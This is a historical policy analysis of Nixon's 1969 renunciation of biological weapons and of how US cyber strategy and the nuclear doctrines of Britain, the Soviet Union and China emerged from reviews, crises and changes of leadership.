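On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked Kissinger for an immediate review of policy on chemical and biological warfare. Kissinger (1969) passed on Nixon's order for one in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. It was the administration's 59th such memorandum in about four months, so an order for a review was not in itself a sign of alarm. State, Defense, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the president's science adviser had to examine the threat, the possible uses of the weapons, the law, the costs and the reactions of allies and the public. The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger moved the deadline from 5 September to 5 October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

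The review produced four options for biological weapons:

- keep a full capability, including lethal agents, to deter and retaliate and perhaps to strike first
- keep only incapacitating agents
- keep only research, for both offence and defence
- keep only research for defence

Laird's office recommended the last option. A National Security Council staff summary reported that every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

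Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy argued the Joint Chiefs' case at a meeting on 30 October, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He suggested using an incapacitating agent before capturing an island. Within two to four days, the agent would give people a high fever lasting a week or more. Kissinger asked whether this might kill people who were already weak, and Vannoy acknowledged that some children, elderly people and invalids would probably die. Vannoy also warned that if a treaty sharply limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it.

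His third argument was harder to answer. He said that nobody could test defences without offensive weapons, so research for defence alone made no sense. Others at the meeting tried to distinguish defensive research from offensive work. The CIA's representative said that defensive research would not prepare for mass production, and the science adviser's representative said that it would leave out engineering development. The final directive, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, confined the programme to defensive research but allowed whatever offensive research was necessary to develop the defences. This exception was probably unavoidable, but it meant that a permitted laboratory could look much like a forbidden one.

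In NSDM 35, Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, lethal or not, and asked Laird how to dispose of the stocks. But he kept a chemical force for retaliation, while extending the no-first-use pledge from lethal chemicals to incapacitating ones. The directive therefore contradicts a National Security Archive overview that says he ended both the biological and chemical offensive programmes.

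The documents show some direct influence on the decision. Laird had told his staff that the term "CBW" should go because it lumped together two separate programmes, and the first item in NSDM 35 abolished it. But Laird had requested the review, and his office favoured the winning option before the October meeting, so the process may partly have confirmed what he already wanted. The same doubt applies to Project Solarium. The review at least forced the Joint Chiefs to explain what the weapons were for to people who could ask follow-up questions, and their answers were thin.

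That same year, the White House also tried to get smaller nuclear options from the Joint Chiefs, but made little progress. The difference is probably that the services had more to lose. Strategic Air Command had built its budget, bases and careers around the nuclear plan, while no service depended on the eight sprayers. The Geneva Protocol also fits this explanation. In NSDM 35, Nixon decided to send it to the Senate but insisted that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The dispute over that exception delayed ratification until 1975.

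### Why the weapons seemed useless

The National Security Council staff thought biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control, and doubted that they could deter anyone. To retaliate with them, a government would first have to notice that an epidemic was an attack and find out who was responsible. It would then have to deliver its own agents and wait for people to fall ill. It could not retaliate with any weapon until it had identified the attacker, and then it could use the nuclear weapons it already had, which work immediately and on a chosen target.

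At the October meeting Kissinger asked why a country that was using nuclear weapons would need biological ones too. Vannoy said it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

A better argument for keeping the weapons was that a president might want an option short of nuclear weapons, because a threat to answer an outbreak of fever with a nuclear strike might not be believable. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, makes this case for chemical and biological weapons together, calling them a buffer between conventional and nuclear war. The argument is much stronger for chemical weapons, which act quickly enough to affect a battle. A biological agent that takes days to work and may infect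 people outside the target area is a poor way to send a measured signal.

The military evidence was mixed, however. According to a footnote in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report, tests had shown that the agents were controllable in uses short of a strategic attack, if planners allowed large safety zones. The science adviser's representative thought there was too little data to judge even the island scenario.

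Another reason for giving up the weapons was the risk of teaching other countries how to make them. The United States already had a nuclear arsenal that few could afford to copy, so it had little to gain from perfecting a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The interagency report said that even a state with limited industry could acquire crude chemical and biological weapons, partly by adapting pharmaceutical plants and reading published research. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could.

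The argument that keeping lethal agents might encourage other countries to do the same looks the most far-sighted today, but it had a modest place in the review's papers. The interagency report gives three arguments against keeping the agents: their effects were hard to confine, they were unnecessary for deterrence, and they limited American flexibility in arms control. It does not list the danger of encouraging other countries. ACDA had pressed that point since the mid-1960s and it may have mattered in conversation, but the written case rested mostly on the weapons' doubtful usefulness.

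### A mild crisis over a different weapon

The review took place amid some turmoil. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after an Army aircraft sprayed nerve agent during a test. On 8 July 1969 nerve agent leaked on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American administration, and more than twenty people, nearly all of them American soldiers, needed treatment. Throughout these years people also protested the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

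The Okinawa incident cannot have caused the review, which had begun six weeks earlier. The Dugway incident came 14 months before the review, and its influence is easier to see. When Kissinger advised Nixon to order the study, he cited "increasing public concern", and the National Security Archive says that Laird acted because he anticipated criticism. Diplomacy added time pressure. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, and in September the Soviet Union proposed one that also covered chemical weapons. The American ambassador to the United Nations told Kissinger that his delegation would be in difficulty without a policy.

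But the incidents and protests all concerned chemicals. If they had determined the outcome, Nixon would presumably have given up nerve gas, but he kept it. He may have given up biological weapons partly because the armed forces cared about them least and he wanted to protect the weapons they valued more. The interagency report gives some support for this, since it also discussed destroying old mustard gas partly for its political value. But this motive does not explain why almost every agency thought biological weapons had little military use, a judgement that was not based on the sheep deaths.

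The decision followed a mild domestic crisis but no military one. Public controversy and the arrival of a new administration helped start the review, and the review then produced the policy. Without Dugway, the subject might have remained unresolved, as it had been since 1963. But Nixon's staff were ordering so many studies that they might have reached the subject anyway, though perhaps not in their first year.

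### Toxins

The November decision left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, such as the one that causes botulism. They cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so in use they resemble chemical weapons, but the Army made them by growing bacteria. Officials disagreed about which half of the new policy covered them. Mauroni notes that at one meeting a Navy captain had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was.

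The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85* opened a second review at the end of December. Michael Guhin of the council's staff had told Kissinger that the real issue was whether toxins were useful as chemical weapons and whether stockpiling them helped national security. The United States was making them only for research. Nixon could have kept all of them, or only those that chemists might one day synthesise without bacteria, but in February 1970 he gave them all up. The resulting directive, summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Toxins*, again allowed only defensive research.

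No accident or protest prompted this second decision, so it is clearer evidence that a review can settle policy by itself. But it was also a much easier decision, because a country that had just renounced biological weapons would have struggled to justify keeping a plant for growing dangerous bacteria.

### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. In March 1971 the Soviet government dropped its demand that a treaty cover chemical weapons too, and in April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans the development, production and possession of biological agents and toxins except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security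 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

American officials had foreseen the problem. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that the United States could not detect violations by its own means, and that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse others. Vannoy said the United States had no ability to identify a hidden production programme without inspections, and the CIA's representative agreed. Richard Pedersen of the State Department replied, in effect, that this mattered less if the United States was going to disarm anyway, because any restraint the treaty produced in other countries would then be a gain.

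The Soviet Union violated the treaty almost from the start. In 1973–74, to expand its secret weapons programme, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

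There is a strong case that the policy failed. The Soviet Union, the country American planners worried about most, built the largest biological weapons programme in history while the United States kept its promise. The Joint Chiefs had correctly warned of an unmatched Soviet capability. Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret, so the renunciation did not persuade them. The treaty may also have made Western governments slower to believe evidence of cheating.

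Most of these objections, though, apply to the treaty rather than to the decision of 1969. Soviet work on biological weapons had begun in the 1920s and continued throughout the American programme, so the American weapons had not prevented it. The Joint Chiefs did not explain how keeping them would have helped. If Soviet leaders had used anthrax or plague against American cities, the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons, which would have been faster and more predictable than biological ones. To counter a hidden Soviet programme, it needed better intelligence and better medical defences. Giving up the weapons prevented neither, because Nixon's directive required the CIA to keep watching other countries and allowed defensive research to continue.

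## Has cyber strategy been made by incidents?

Nixon's officials settled American policy on biological weapons in a review that took about six months. No review has settled policy on cyber operations, which use computer networks to spy on an opponent or disrupt and damage its systems. American presidents have issued directives on protecting electronic information since the 1970s, and several of the best-known steps in cyber policy came soon after an incident.

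| Event | Response | Lag | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film *WarGames*, June 1983 | NSDD-145, a presidential directive on computer security, September 1984 | 15 months | Warnings since 1967 and a 1977 directive on communications |
| Morris worm, November 1988 | First computer emergency response team | Weeks | Knowledge of the software flaws, but no team |
| Eligible Receiver exercise, June 1997, and real intrusions, February 1998 | First joint command for defending military networks, December 1998 | 18 months and 10 months | Three years of similar recommendations |
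| Breach of classified networks, autumn 2008 | Order to create Cyber Command, June 2009 | 8 months | Separate organisations for attack and defence |
| Russian interference in the November 2016 election | The "defend forward" policy, September 2018 | 22 months | Papers by scholars working with the military |

Most of these responses were new organisations or new rules for protecting computers. Only "defend forward" was a doctrine for using cyber operations against other states, and it took the longest.

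### A warning from 1967 and a film

In April 1967, just before the Pentagon's research agency began to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, wrote a paper on the security of shared computers. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, Ware was concerned that a network is only as secure as its least secure part, so an intruder who gets into an unprotected machine may reach the secrets on a protected one.

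Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* explains why the warning had so little effect. The ARPANET's designers begged their superiors not to impose a security requirement. They said that would be like asking the Wright brothers for a first aeroplane that could carry twenty passengers for fifty miles, and they thought the Soviet Union was decades away from building anything similar. Their argument was reasonable in 1967, because security would have required money and time immediately, nobody had yet attacked such a network, and its few users mostly knew one another. Ware went on to lead a Pentagon study of the problem, but by then the engineers were building the network without the protections he wanted.

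Some sixteen years later, Ware's warning reached the president through a film. The writers of *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, had consulted Ware, as one of them recalled in MEL Magazine. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. A few days later he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether someone could really do this. Vessey replied a week later, "the problem is much worse than you think", as quoted in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*.

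The usual version of the story ends with Reagan signing NSDD-145 as a result. Nearly all the retellings depend on Kaplan (2016), who does not claim that the policy came from the film. He writes that Vessey could answer quickly, and aides could draft such a detailed directive, because a small group of scientists and spies had been worried for more than a decade.

The text of the directive supports him. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) is mostly about foreign intelligence services intercepting American communications and reading government data. It mentions terrorists and criminals only briefly, and it continues programmes begun under a directive from President Carter. In July 1984, two months before Reagan signed it, American technicians found Soviet listening devices inside typewriters at the embassy in Moscow. That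 discovery was much closer to the directive's main concern than the film's teenage hacker was. The film probably got the president's attention, but specialists had already worked out most of the directive's content.

NSDD-145 made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager for the security of government computer systems. It also directed the government to help private companies protect sensitive information. Members of Congress disliked giving a secret military agency so much influence over civilian data, and in 1987 Congress passed a law giving responsibility for unclassified civilian government systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

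### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but administrators could have blocked it by making their machines falsely report one, so Morris had it copy itself anyway about one time in seven. This was far too often. Copies accumulated on machines that the worm reached repeatedly, and many slowed to a halt. A common but rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

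Within a day or so, experts at several universities worked out how to stop the worm, but they had trouble telling anyone because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency was funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that administrators could telephone in an emergency. Other countries and companies later copied it.

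This is probably the best example of a cyber incident that determined the content of the response as well as its timing. Specialists knew about the flaws, but nobody seems to have had a detailed plan for a response team. The team was also cheap, took no authority from anyone, and dealt with the problem people had just experienced.

### An exercise that worked like an incident

In 1996 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called for "extraordinary action" to protect military networks. Its chairmen pointed out that this was the third year in a row the board had made similar recommendations.

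The Pentagon's next exercise, Eligible Receiver, gave officials a kind of evidence that another report could not have provided. From 9 to 13 June 1997, an NSA team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, a set of briefing slides, describes two kinds of computer attack. The team only simulated attacks on electric power and emergency telephone lines in American cities, using known weaknesses. But it actually broke into military computers, where it changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted telephone service. It used only tools that any hacker could get.

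Martelle (2018) reports in *Eligible Receiver 97*, using newly declassified documents, that the exercise also had a physical side, with a ship hijacking and hostages at satellite tracking stations. The team's chief targeting officer said the defenders were on the run by the third day, although his side had done only about 30 percent of what it could have.

Eligible Receiver was much harder to dismiss as unrealistic than a study, whose assumptions a commander can reject, because the intruders were inside the actual computers. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* records that the organisers briefed senior commanders on 25 June, less than two weeks after the exercise ended. One of the main findings was that the Pentagon had no structure or process for coordinating the defence of its networks.

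Even so, the Pentagon had not created one by February 1998, when intruders began breaking into military computers around the country. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the connections passed through the United Arab Emirates, so officials feared a coordinated attack on the deployment. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Israeli police later arrested a third hacker, who may have coached them. The intruders had used a well-known flaw that administrators could have patched. In their slides, the Joint Chiefs concluded that the episode, code-named Solar Sunrise, confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver.

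In December 1998 the Pentagon set up the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) shows that familiar arguments between the services took up much of the time before this. The services' operations deputies wanted to expand an existing centre at an Air Force base in Texas, but the Joint Chiefs preferred a new unit beside the agency that ran the Pentagon's networks. The Navy objected to letting the task force take automatic control of a unit's computers during an attack, and to a draft charter that gave the top two posts to Air Force officers.

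Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the task force. This slightly oversimplifies the sequence, since the plan took shape only after the real intrusions and the Defense Science Board had been asking for action for years. Herb Lin of Stanford University says more modestly, in E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, that the exercise got the attention of people who would otherwise have taken no notice.

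### The breach of 2008

In the autumn of 2008 NSA analysts found malicious software on networks that carried secret military plans. Classified networks are not connected to the public internet, but somebody had apparently plugged an infected memory stick into a military laptop in the Middle East. The software copied itself to other machines and tried to contact its controllers. The Pentagon banned memory sticks and spent more than a year cleaning up. In June 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which began work in 2010 under the director of the NSA.

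The breach made the reorganisation more urgent, but the units and the argument for combining them already existed. After 1998 the Pentagon had renamed its defensive task force twice and moved it from one command to another, while a separate unit planned attacks. Officers had been arguing that the people who broke into foreign networks best understood how to defend American ones. The new command combined the two missions, but Gates did not say when the United States would use cyber operations against another state or what it hoped to achieve with them.

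Other serious incidents led to no comparable change. In 2015 the government discovered that Chinese hackers had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people, including background checks on holders of security clearances. American officials were alarmed, but many regarded the theft as the kind of ordinary espionage they would gladly have carried out themselves.

### Persistent engagement

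The most developed American doctrine for cyber operations came from an argument about deterrence. In 2017 Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in an article that deterrence was not a credible strategy for cyberspace. Harknett, a political scientist, had just spent a year as a resident scholar at Cyber Command. The command adopted much the same reasoning in its spring 2018 guiding document and called the approach persistent engagement. In September the Pentagon announced that it would "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity well short of armed conflict.

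Nuclear deterrence succeeds if a rare and terrible event never happens. Fischerkeller and Harknett pointed out that states in cyberspace are in constant contact because their networks are connected, and that they probe one another every day. Most intrusions do too little damage to justify serious retaliation, so a threat to retaliate is not believable. If a government responds forcefully only to attacks that do at least 100 units of damage, an opponent can carry out fifty intrusions that do 10 units each, for a total of 500, without provoking that response. On this view, a government should operate continuously inside its opponent's networks, find out what the opponent is preparing, and make that work slower and more expensive.

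This idea can be traced from scholars to a military command and then to national policy, much as William Kaufmann's proposal for sparing cities reached McNamara. Russian interference in the 2016 election helped create demand for it. Carrying out the policy also required approval for cyber operations, which President Trump made easier for the military to get in 2018. During that November's congressional elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Russian company that had spread propaganda in 2016.

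Critics worry most about escalation. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, argued in 2019 that more contact might teach opponents restraint but might equally provoke them to attack harder. He added that there was no agreed way to tell which was happening. An American team inside a Russian network may be there only to get early warning of an attack, but the Russians cannot easily tell this apart from preparation for a first strike. Nuclear planners faced the same problem with counterforce weapons. Disrupting hostile activity at its source can also mean interfering with computers in an allied country, whose government may object.

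The results of defending forward are hard to judge. In December 2020 a private security company discovered that Russian intelligence had put malicious code into updates for software made by SolarWinds, and had used it to enter at least nine federal agencies. Two years of the policy had neither prevented nor detected the intrusion. Supporters can reply that no policy stops all espionage, and that Russia might have done more if the United States had been passive, but there is no good way to check the second claim.

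*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye 2017) challenges the claim about deterrence. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had also served in the Pentagon, thinks nuclear analogies have misled people into expecting deterrence to prevent every attack, though governments don't expect laws against burglary to prevent every burglary. A state can also discourage attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, and trade can discourage them because the attacker would suffer from damage to its trading partner. Nye's argument is compatible with a narrow version of persistent engagement, since Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that threats may still prevent the most destructive attacks. They and Nye disagree mainly about how much can be done about less destructive attacks.

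### A second Solarium

In August 2018 Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, named after Eisenhower's Project Solarium, with legislators, officials and outside experts among its members. In March 2020 the commission published a strategy of "layered cyber deterrence", which combined promoting rules of behaviour, making American networks harder to attack and punishing attackers. The strategy kept "defend forward" as one part and came with 82 recommendations. The commission wrote many of these as draft laws, which made them easier for Congress to pass.

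Congress adopted the best-known proposal, a national cyber director in the White House, in its annual defence bill. Both chambers had passed the final text by 11 December 2020, two days before the SolarWinds breach became public. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, so the new post is easy to mistake for a response to SolarWinds.

*Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report* (Edwards, 2024) gives an earlier count, in which the government had fully implemented 25 of the 82 recommendations (30.5 percent). The share later reached 48 percent, or about 39, but then fell. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), from the Washington research institute that continues the commission's work, puts it at about 35 percent, or 29, with another 34 percent nearly complete and 17 percent on track. An office or a partnership with industry, unlike a treaty or a missile, can stop working when it loses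 its staff, money or support. The commission shows that planners can get many proposals through Congress without waiting for a disaster, although keeping them in place has been harder.

### The strategy in force in 2026

The current national strategy is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March. It is only a few pages long and has six parts, from "shape adversary behavior" to training more specialists. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds precedents for all six in earlier policy and compares the first to the Solarium Commission's layered deterrence. The White House promises to use the full range of offensive and defensive cyber operations and to confront opponents before they enter American networks, which sounds much like defending forward.

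The larger change is that the White House wants to give private companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". The Congressional Research Service takes this to suggest that companies would act against hackers directly. In August 2026 the administration authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets, which *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) likens to the old practice of licensing privateers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* describes the arrangement more narrowly, as firms working with federal law enforcement. It also reports that the main civilian cyber agency has designed its own plan to carry out the March strategy by 2030. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was preparing a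 separate strategy, which officials expected in September.

No single incident seems to have prompted the March strategy. News of a suspected Chinese breach of an FBI wiretap system came shortly before it, but Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) calls the document "long-delayed", so officials must have been working on it for some time. The White House refers to a growing number of threats and boasts of American successes, including operations against Iran and Venezuela, but cites no particular attack on the United States as its reason. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave a general reason in MeriTalk's *Cairncross Highlights Next Steps for National Cyber Strategy*, saying that opponents should not be able to operate "cost-free".

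Changes of president explain the strategies better than incidents do. Trump's first administration issued a national cyber strategy in 2018, Biden's issued another in 2023, and Trump's second administration replaced Biden's. The 2018 strategy was the first in 15 years (Cronk, *White House Releases First National Cyber Strategy in 15 Years*). The 2008 breach, the theft of the personnel records and the interference in the 2016 election all happened during that gap.

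### Why so many incidents settled so little

*Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) compared how governments had learned about nuclear and cyber technology. Nye thought that strategic thinking about cyberspace had been going on for about as long as nuclear strategy had by 1960, but that its ideas were only about as developed as those of nuclear strategy in 1950. Analysts had not yet worked out how offence, defence, deterrence and escalation fitted together.

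Cyber strategists have had more evidence to work with than nuclear strategists. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nuclear strategists had to reason from assumptions, whereas hackers, criminals and spies carry out cyberattacks every day. But most of these attacks involve theft or disruption. As Nye observed, strategists can learn little from them about how two states would behave in a real cyber war.

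It is also often unclear what happened in a cyber incident or who was responsible. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an intruder can hide in a network for months and leave false clues about who sent him. During Solar Sunrise, the evidence was consistent with either an Iraqi operation or an intrusion by two teenagers, and the two would have called for very different strategies. Attribution has improved since then, and American prosecutors have charged Russian and Chinese officers by name. If attribution had been the main obstacle to settling doctrine, doctrine should have become more settled over the past decade than it has.

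The low stakes of each incident probably matter more. Nye quotes the analyst Martin Libicki as saying that losing computer networks could return the United States to the economy of the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return it to the Stone Age. Attackers can also spread the damage over many small incidents, none of which keeps a president's attention for long. Nye noted in 2011 that cyberspace had not yet had anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened leaders on both sides at once.

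Private ownership limits how far a government can act on what it has learned. Companies own most of the internet, and Nye reports that 90 percent of military telephone and internet traffic travels over civilian networks. A company will usually pay only to prevent its own losses. If it faces a 10 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million and everyone else $9 million, it has reason to spend up to $100,000 on prevention, although prevention would be worth up to $1 million to the country. The government could impose rules, but for many years it mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. In May 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for several days. Within three weeks the government required pipeline operators to report attacks.

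Secrecy keeps people from learning even from the incidents that do occur. Companies hide breaches to protect their reputations and share prices. The Pentagon did not publicly confirm the 2008 breach until 2010, and the leader of the attacking team in Eligible Receiver was still trying to get its records declassified more than twenty years after the exercise. Nuclear strategy was secret too, but Brodie and Schelling could reason about it from outside because everyone knew roughly what a bomb would do to a city. The effect of a cyber weapon depends on a particular flaw in particular software, and an opponent who learns of the flaw can repair it. A government that demonstrates a capability therefore risks losing it, which makes it harder to deter opponents and harder for outsiders to check whether its doctrine makes sense.

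Nye's comparison may make nuclear strategy look more settled than it was, since the first integrated war plan owed so little to the analysts' theory. But nuclear strategists did broadly agree that the first aim was to prevent an attack. Specialists in cyber strategy still disagree about whether to try to deter most attacks or to accept them as constant and fight back every day.

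## Did other nuclear states reach their doctrines by the same route?

Gavin points out that histories of the nuclear age usually focus on the superpowers and treat other states as secondary. Most of what historians know about crises and planning comes from American files. If either crises or planning generally produces strategy, it should have done so in other nuclear states too. Britain, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan reached their nuclear doctrines at very different speeds.

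### Britain

British officials wrote down the idea of deterrence by retaliation before Brodie did, and before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. In mid-1945 a committee under Henry Tizard, who had helped to build Britain's air defences, reported that "the only answer we can see" to the bomb was readiness to retaliate with it. The committee added that knowing this might deter an aggressor, according to Pyke's *Air Marshal Sir John Slessor*. In January 1947, after Congress had cut off American nuclear cooperation, ministers decided to build a British bomb.

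The idea became a full strategy in 1952, mainly because Britain was short of money. In February NATO governments agreed at Lisbon to raise 96 divisions by 1954, while Rab Butler, the chancellor, was telling the cabinet that the economy could not support the existing rearmament programme. In March the defence minister apparently asked the three service chiefs for a new strategy. They left their daily work to their deputies and met at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 28 April to 2 May. Wheeler (1988), in *The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee*, reconstructed their Global Strategy Paper from related files because the government had not released it. The chiefs proposed to rely on the American threat of immediate atomic retaliation and to build up conventional forces more slowly. They also wanted a British force, apparently of 240 bombers by 1958, partly to attack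 Soviet airfields that threatened Britain but might matter less to the Americans.

Britain's Global Strategy Paper reached ministers in June 1952, sixteen months before Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2. Washington probably borrowed little from it, although Time called it the first blueprint of Eisenhower's New Look. When Sir John Slessor, the head of the Royal Air Force, presented the paper in Washington that July, Truman's officials thought the British had exaggerated the deterrent power of American bombers and underestimated the risk of war in 1954. Eisenhower's advisers, who also needed to save money, could have reached a similar conclusion without British help.

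Pyke gives Slessor most of the credit for the paper. Wheeler thinks it was less original than its reputation suggests, since the chiefs had held many of its ideas since the 1940s, and that it partly reflects bargaining among them. Slessor expected a short atomic war, which would leave little need for a large navy. Admiral Rhoderick McGrigor, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that both sides would keep fighting at sea after the atomic exchange, in a "broken-backed" war. His colleagues accepted the phrase but provided little money to prepare for such a war. Slessor later admitted that he had never believed in the idea and that the chiefs had included it for McGrigor's sake.

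The Korean War led Attlee's government to order 25 Valiant jet bombers before the prototype had flown. It also led to an expensive rearmament programme that Churchill's ministers then wanted to cut, so the war influenced British strategy partly through the cost of rearmament.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but its officers could hardly discuss what it meant. Stalin had taught that "permanently operating factors", such as the army's morale and the stability of the home front, decide wars, and that surprise gives only a temporary advantage. This belief suited Stalin, whom Germany had surprised in 1941. According to *Soviet Strategy After Stalin*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, officers could do little more than recite the factors and look for examples in their own wartime campaigns. Mahnken, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Strategic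 Interaction in the Second Nuclear Age*, cite the historian William Green, who suggests that Soviet leaders may also have stayed silent to avoid drawing Western attention to a field in which they were weak.

Stalin died in March 1953. That September, General Nikolai Talensky questioned the accepted laws of war in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's restricted journal. In their classified history, *Certain Questions of the Development of Soviet Military Art* (1977), the Soviet officers Kolganov, Lototskiy and Vnotchenko date a new period in Soviet military thinking from the end of 1953. In 1955 Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov, a tank commander, argued in *Military Thought* that surprise could be one of the decisive conditions of success in a nuclear war.

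American analysts followed the argument mainly through Soviet speeches and publications. CIA's *Politics and Doctrinal Differences Among the Soviet Military Elite* (1955) identifies Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky as a supporter of a new strategic concept, while Khrushchev and Marshal Georgy Zhukov had stayed silent. The revision was cautious. A later CIA report (1959) describes a compromise in which officers accepted that a surprise attack could be extremely destructive, but denied that it could defeat a strong, well-prepared opponent. They also kept repeating Stalin's formula.

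In December 1959 the Soviet government created the Strategic Rocket Forces, a separate service for long-range missiles. On 14 January 1960 Khrushchev announced a new doctrine to the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. As Scott and Scott summarise it, the doctrine held that the country should expect a surprise attack, but that such an attack would not win the war by itself. Khrushchev also planned to cut the armed forces by about a third, so the Soviet Union too expected nuclear weapons to let it spend less on soldiers.

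No crisis fits this timetable well. The debate began because Stalin had died, and the doctrine was in place before the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Soviet build-up after the Cuban missile crisis. The German invasion was probably the shock that influenced Soviet officers most. Mahnken and colleagues quote Andrei Grechko, defence minister from 1967 to 1976, who wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1941 "by waiting to be struck on the head". Soviet missiles were vulnerable and took a long time to fuel, so through the 1960s the plan was to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Officers could not openly draw this lesson from the invasion while Stalin was alive.

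In the Soviet Union, professional officers did the work that civilians at RAND did in the United States. They ran the academies and journals and controlled military data, to which civilian foreign policy institutes had little access. Sokolovsky and a group of other officers set out a general theory in the 1962 book *Military Strategy*, which treated nuclear war as something to prepare for and win. In interviews after the Cold War, which Mahnken and colleagues cite, former officials said that believing in victory was an ideological duty until about the mid-1970s.

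The two countries' war plans differed much less than their theories did. SIOP-62, the American war plan, also provided for an enormous pre-emptive attack, so the difference in theory does not show that civilian analysts made American strategy more restrained.

### China

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 probably added urgency to Mao Zedong's existing wish for a nuclear bomb. Chinese guns began shelling Taiwanese-held islands near the mainland in September 1954, and Mao and other party leaders approved a nuclear programme on 15 January 1955. The most explicit American nuclear threats of the crisis came two months later, in March. Mao had been concerned about American nuclear weapons since before the crisis. Fravel and Medeiros's *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* quotes him writing during the Korean War that if the United States used atomic bombs, China had none and "can only allow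 it to strike". Chinese geologists had also found uranium in 1954, which made a programme more practical.

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. For about twenty years it added very little to that promise. By Fravel and Medeiros's figures, it had perhaps 75 warheads ten years after the test and 151 in 1985, when each superpower had more than fifty times as many. Before the 1980s it had no missile that could reach Moscow or Washington. Its rocket force, the Second Artillery, did not set up a headquarters office to study strategy until 1978, and its first systematic manual on nuclear operations came in the mid-1980s.

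This is puzzling because China had faced Soviet hints of a nuclear attack in 1969, when its force was small and easy to destroy. Fravel and Medeiros give two explanations, the more important being the leaders' beliefs. Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful for deterring nuclear attack and resisting blackmail, but not for winning battles. They also thought a few were enough. In 1967 Mao reportedly said that nobody could bomb his cities once he had six atomic bombs. Fravel and Medeiros call the resulting strategy assured retaliation, which means keeping a small force that can survive an attack and strike back. For decades nobody defined how many weapons had to survive or how much damage they had to do.

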